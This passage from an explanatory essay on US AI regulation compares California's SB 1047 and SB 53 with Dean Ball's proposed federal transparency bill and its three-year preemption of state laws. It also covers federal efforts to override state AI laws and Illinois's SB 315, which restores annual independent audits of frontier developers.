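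### Ball's bargain

Shortly after Newsom signed SB 53, Ball used Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* to propose a trade. Large developers would accept a permanent federal duty to disclose their safety practices, based on the California law, and in return states could not pass certain AI laws for three years. He now thought the real-world evidence that frontier models could meaningfully help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology was enough to justify "modest policy action".

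Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, set the proposal out as a draft statute.

| | SB 1047, enrolled | SB 53 | Ball's federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent $1 billion on frontier AI research in three years |
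| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criteria for stopping | The plan must say when the developer would shut a model down | Developer's choice | The plan must say when training or release would stop |
| Independent audit | Every year | None | None, but the plan must describe any outside assessment |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Enforcement | Attorney General | Attorney General | Federal Trade Commission |

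Ball's draft would require more than SB 53 in one respect, because every covered developer would have to write down its criteria for stopping a training run. Yet one of its stated purposes is to avoid "a patchwork of precautionary AI regulations". His disclosure duty would apply before any harm occurred, so by "precautionary" he must have meant something narrower than acting early. His explanation suggests he objected to rules telling developers how to reduce risks, but would accept rules requiring them to explain how they do it.

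The three-year pause blocks new state obligations on developers in four areas: pricing algorithms, discrimination, mental health and disclosure. Read literally, it would suspend most of SB 53, which is about disclosure. It would not suspend a ban like SB 1047's on releasing dangerous models, because such a ban doesn't clearly belong to any of the four areas. Ball can hardly have wanted that result, since he had earlier helped write a federal bill, presented in From the New World's *Making SB 1047 illegal*, to override state laws like SB 1047.

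The federal government has kept trying to override state AI laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and asked his advisers for a legislative proposal. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stayed in force. The White House then opposed a Utah bill that Haskins, a vice president of the free-market Heartland Institute, defended as "restrained" and "transparency-first" in *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation*. He warned conservatives not to confuse limited government with having no rules for the biggest companies. The survey in *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, runs to June 2026, when overriding the states was still only a goal.

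### The return of the auditor

CSIS found that modest state laws matching what companies already did had passed, while the strictest proposals had failed. Groups worried about AI safety thought the modest laws were too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that "mere transparency is insufficient". The objection is reasonable, because without an auditor the state depends largely on employees to reveal that a company has broken its own framework.

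Illinois's SB 315 restores the independent audits that California removed, requiring them annually from 2028. New York's act stayed close to SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. An audit requirement moves back toward SB 1047, but it isn't the same as requiring proof of safety. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its plan without knowing whether the model is dangerous, and unless the law makes release depend on the auditor's verdict, the company can still release a model whose safety is in doubt.

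The think tanks that fought SB 1047 do not seem to have responded to the Illinois audits in any detail, but their earlier statements suggest that they would disagree about them. Omaar counted the lack of yearly outside audits as one of SB 53's merits. Ball proposed voluntary outside certification, so he could object that Illinois's audits are compulsory without returning to the argument over the burden of proof.
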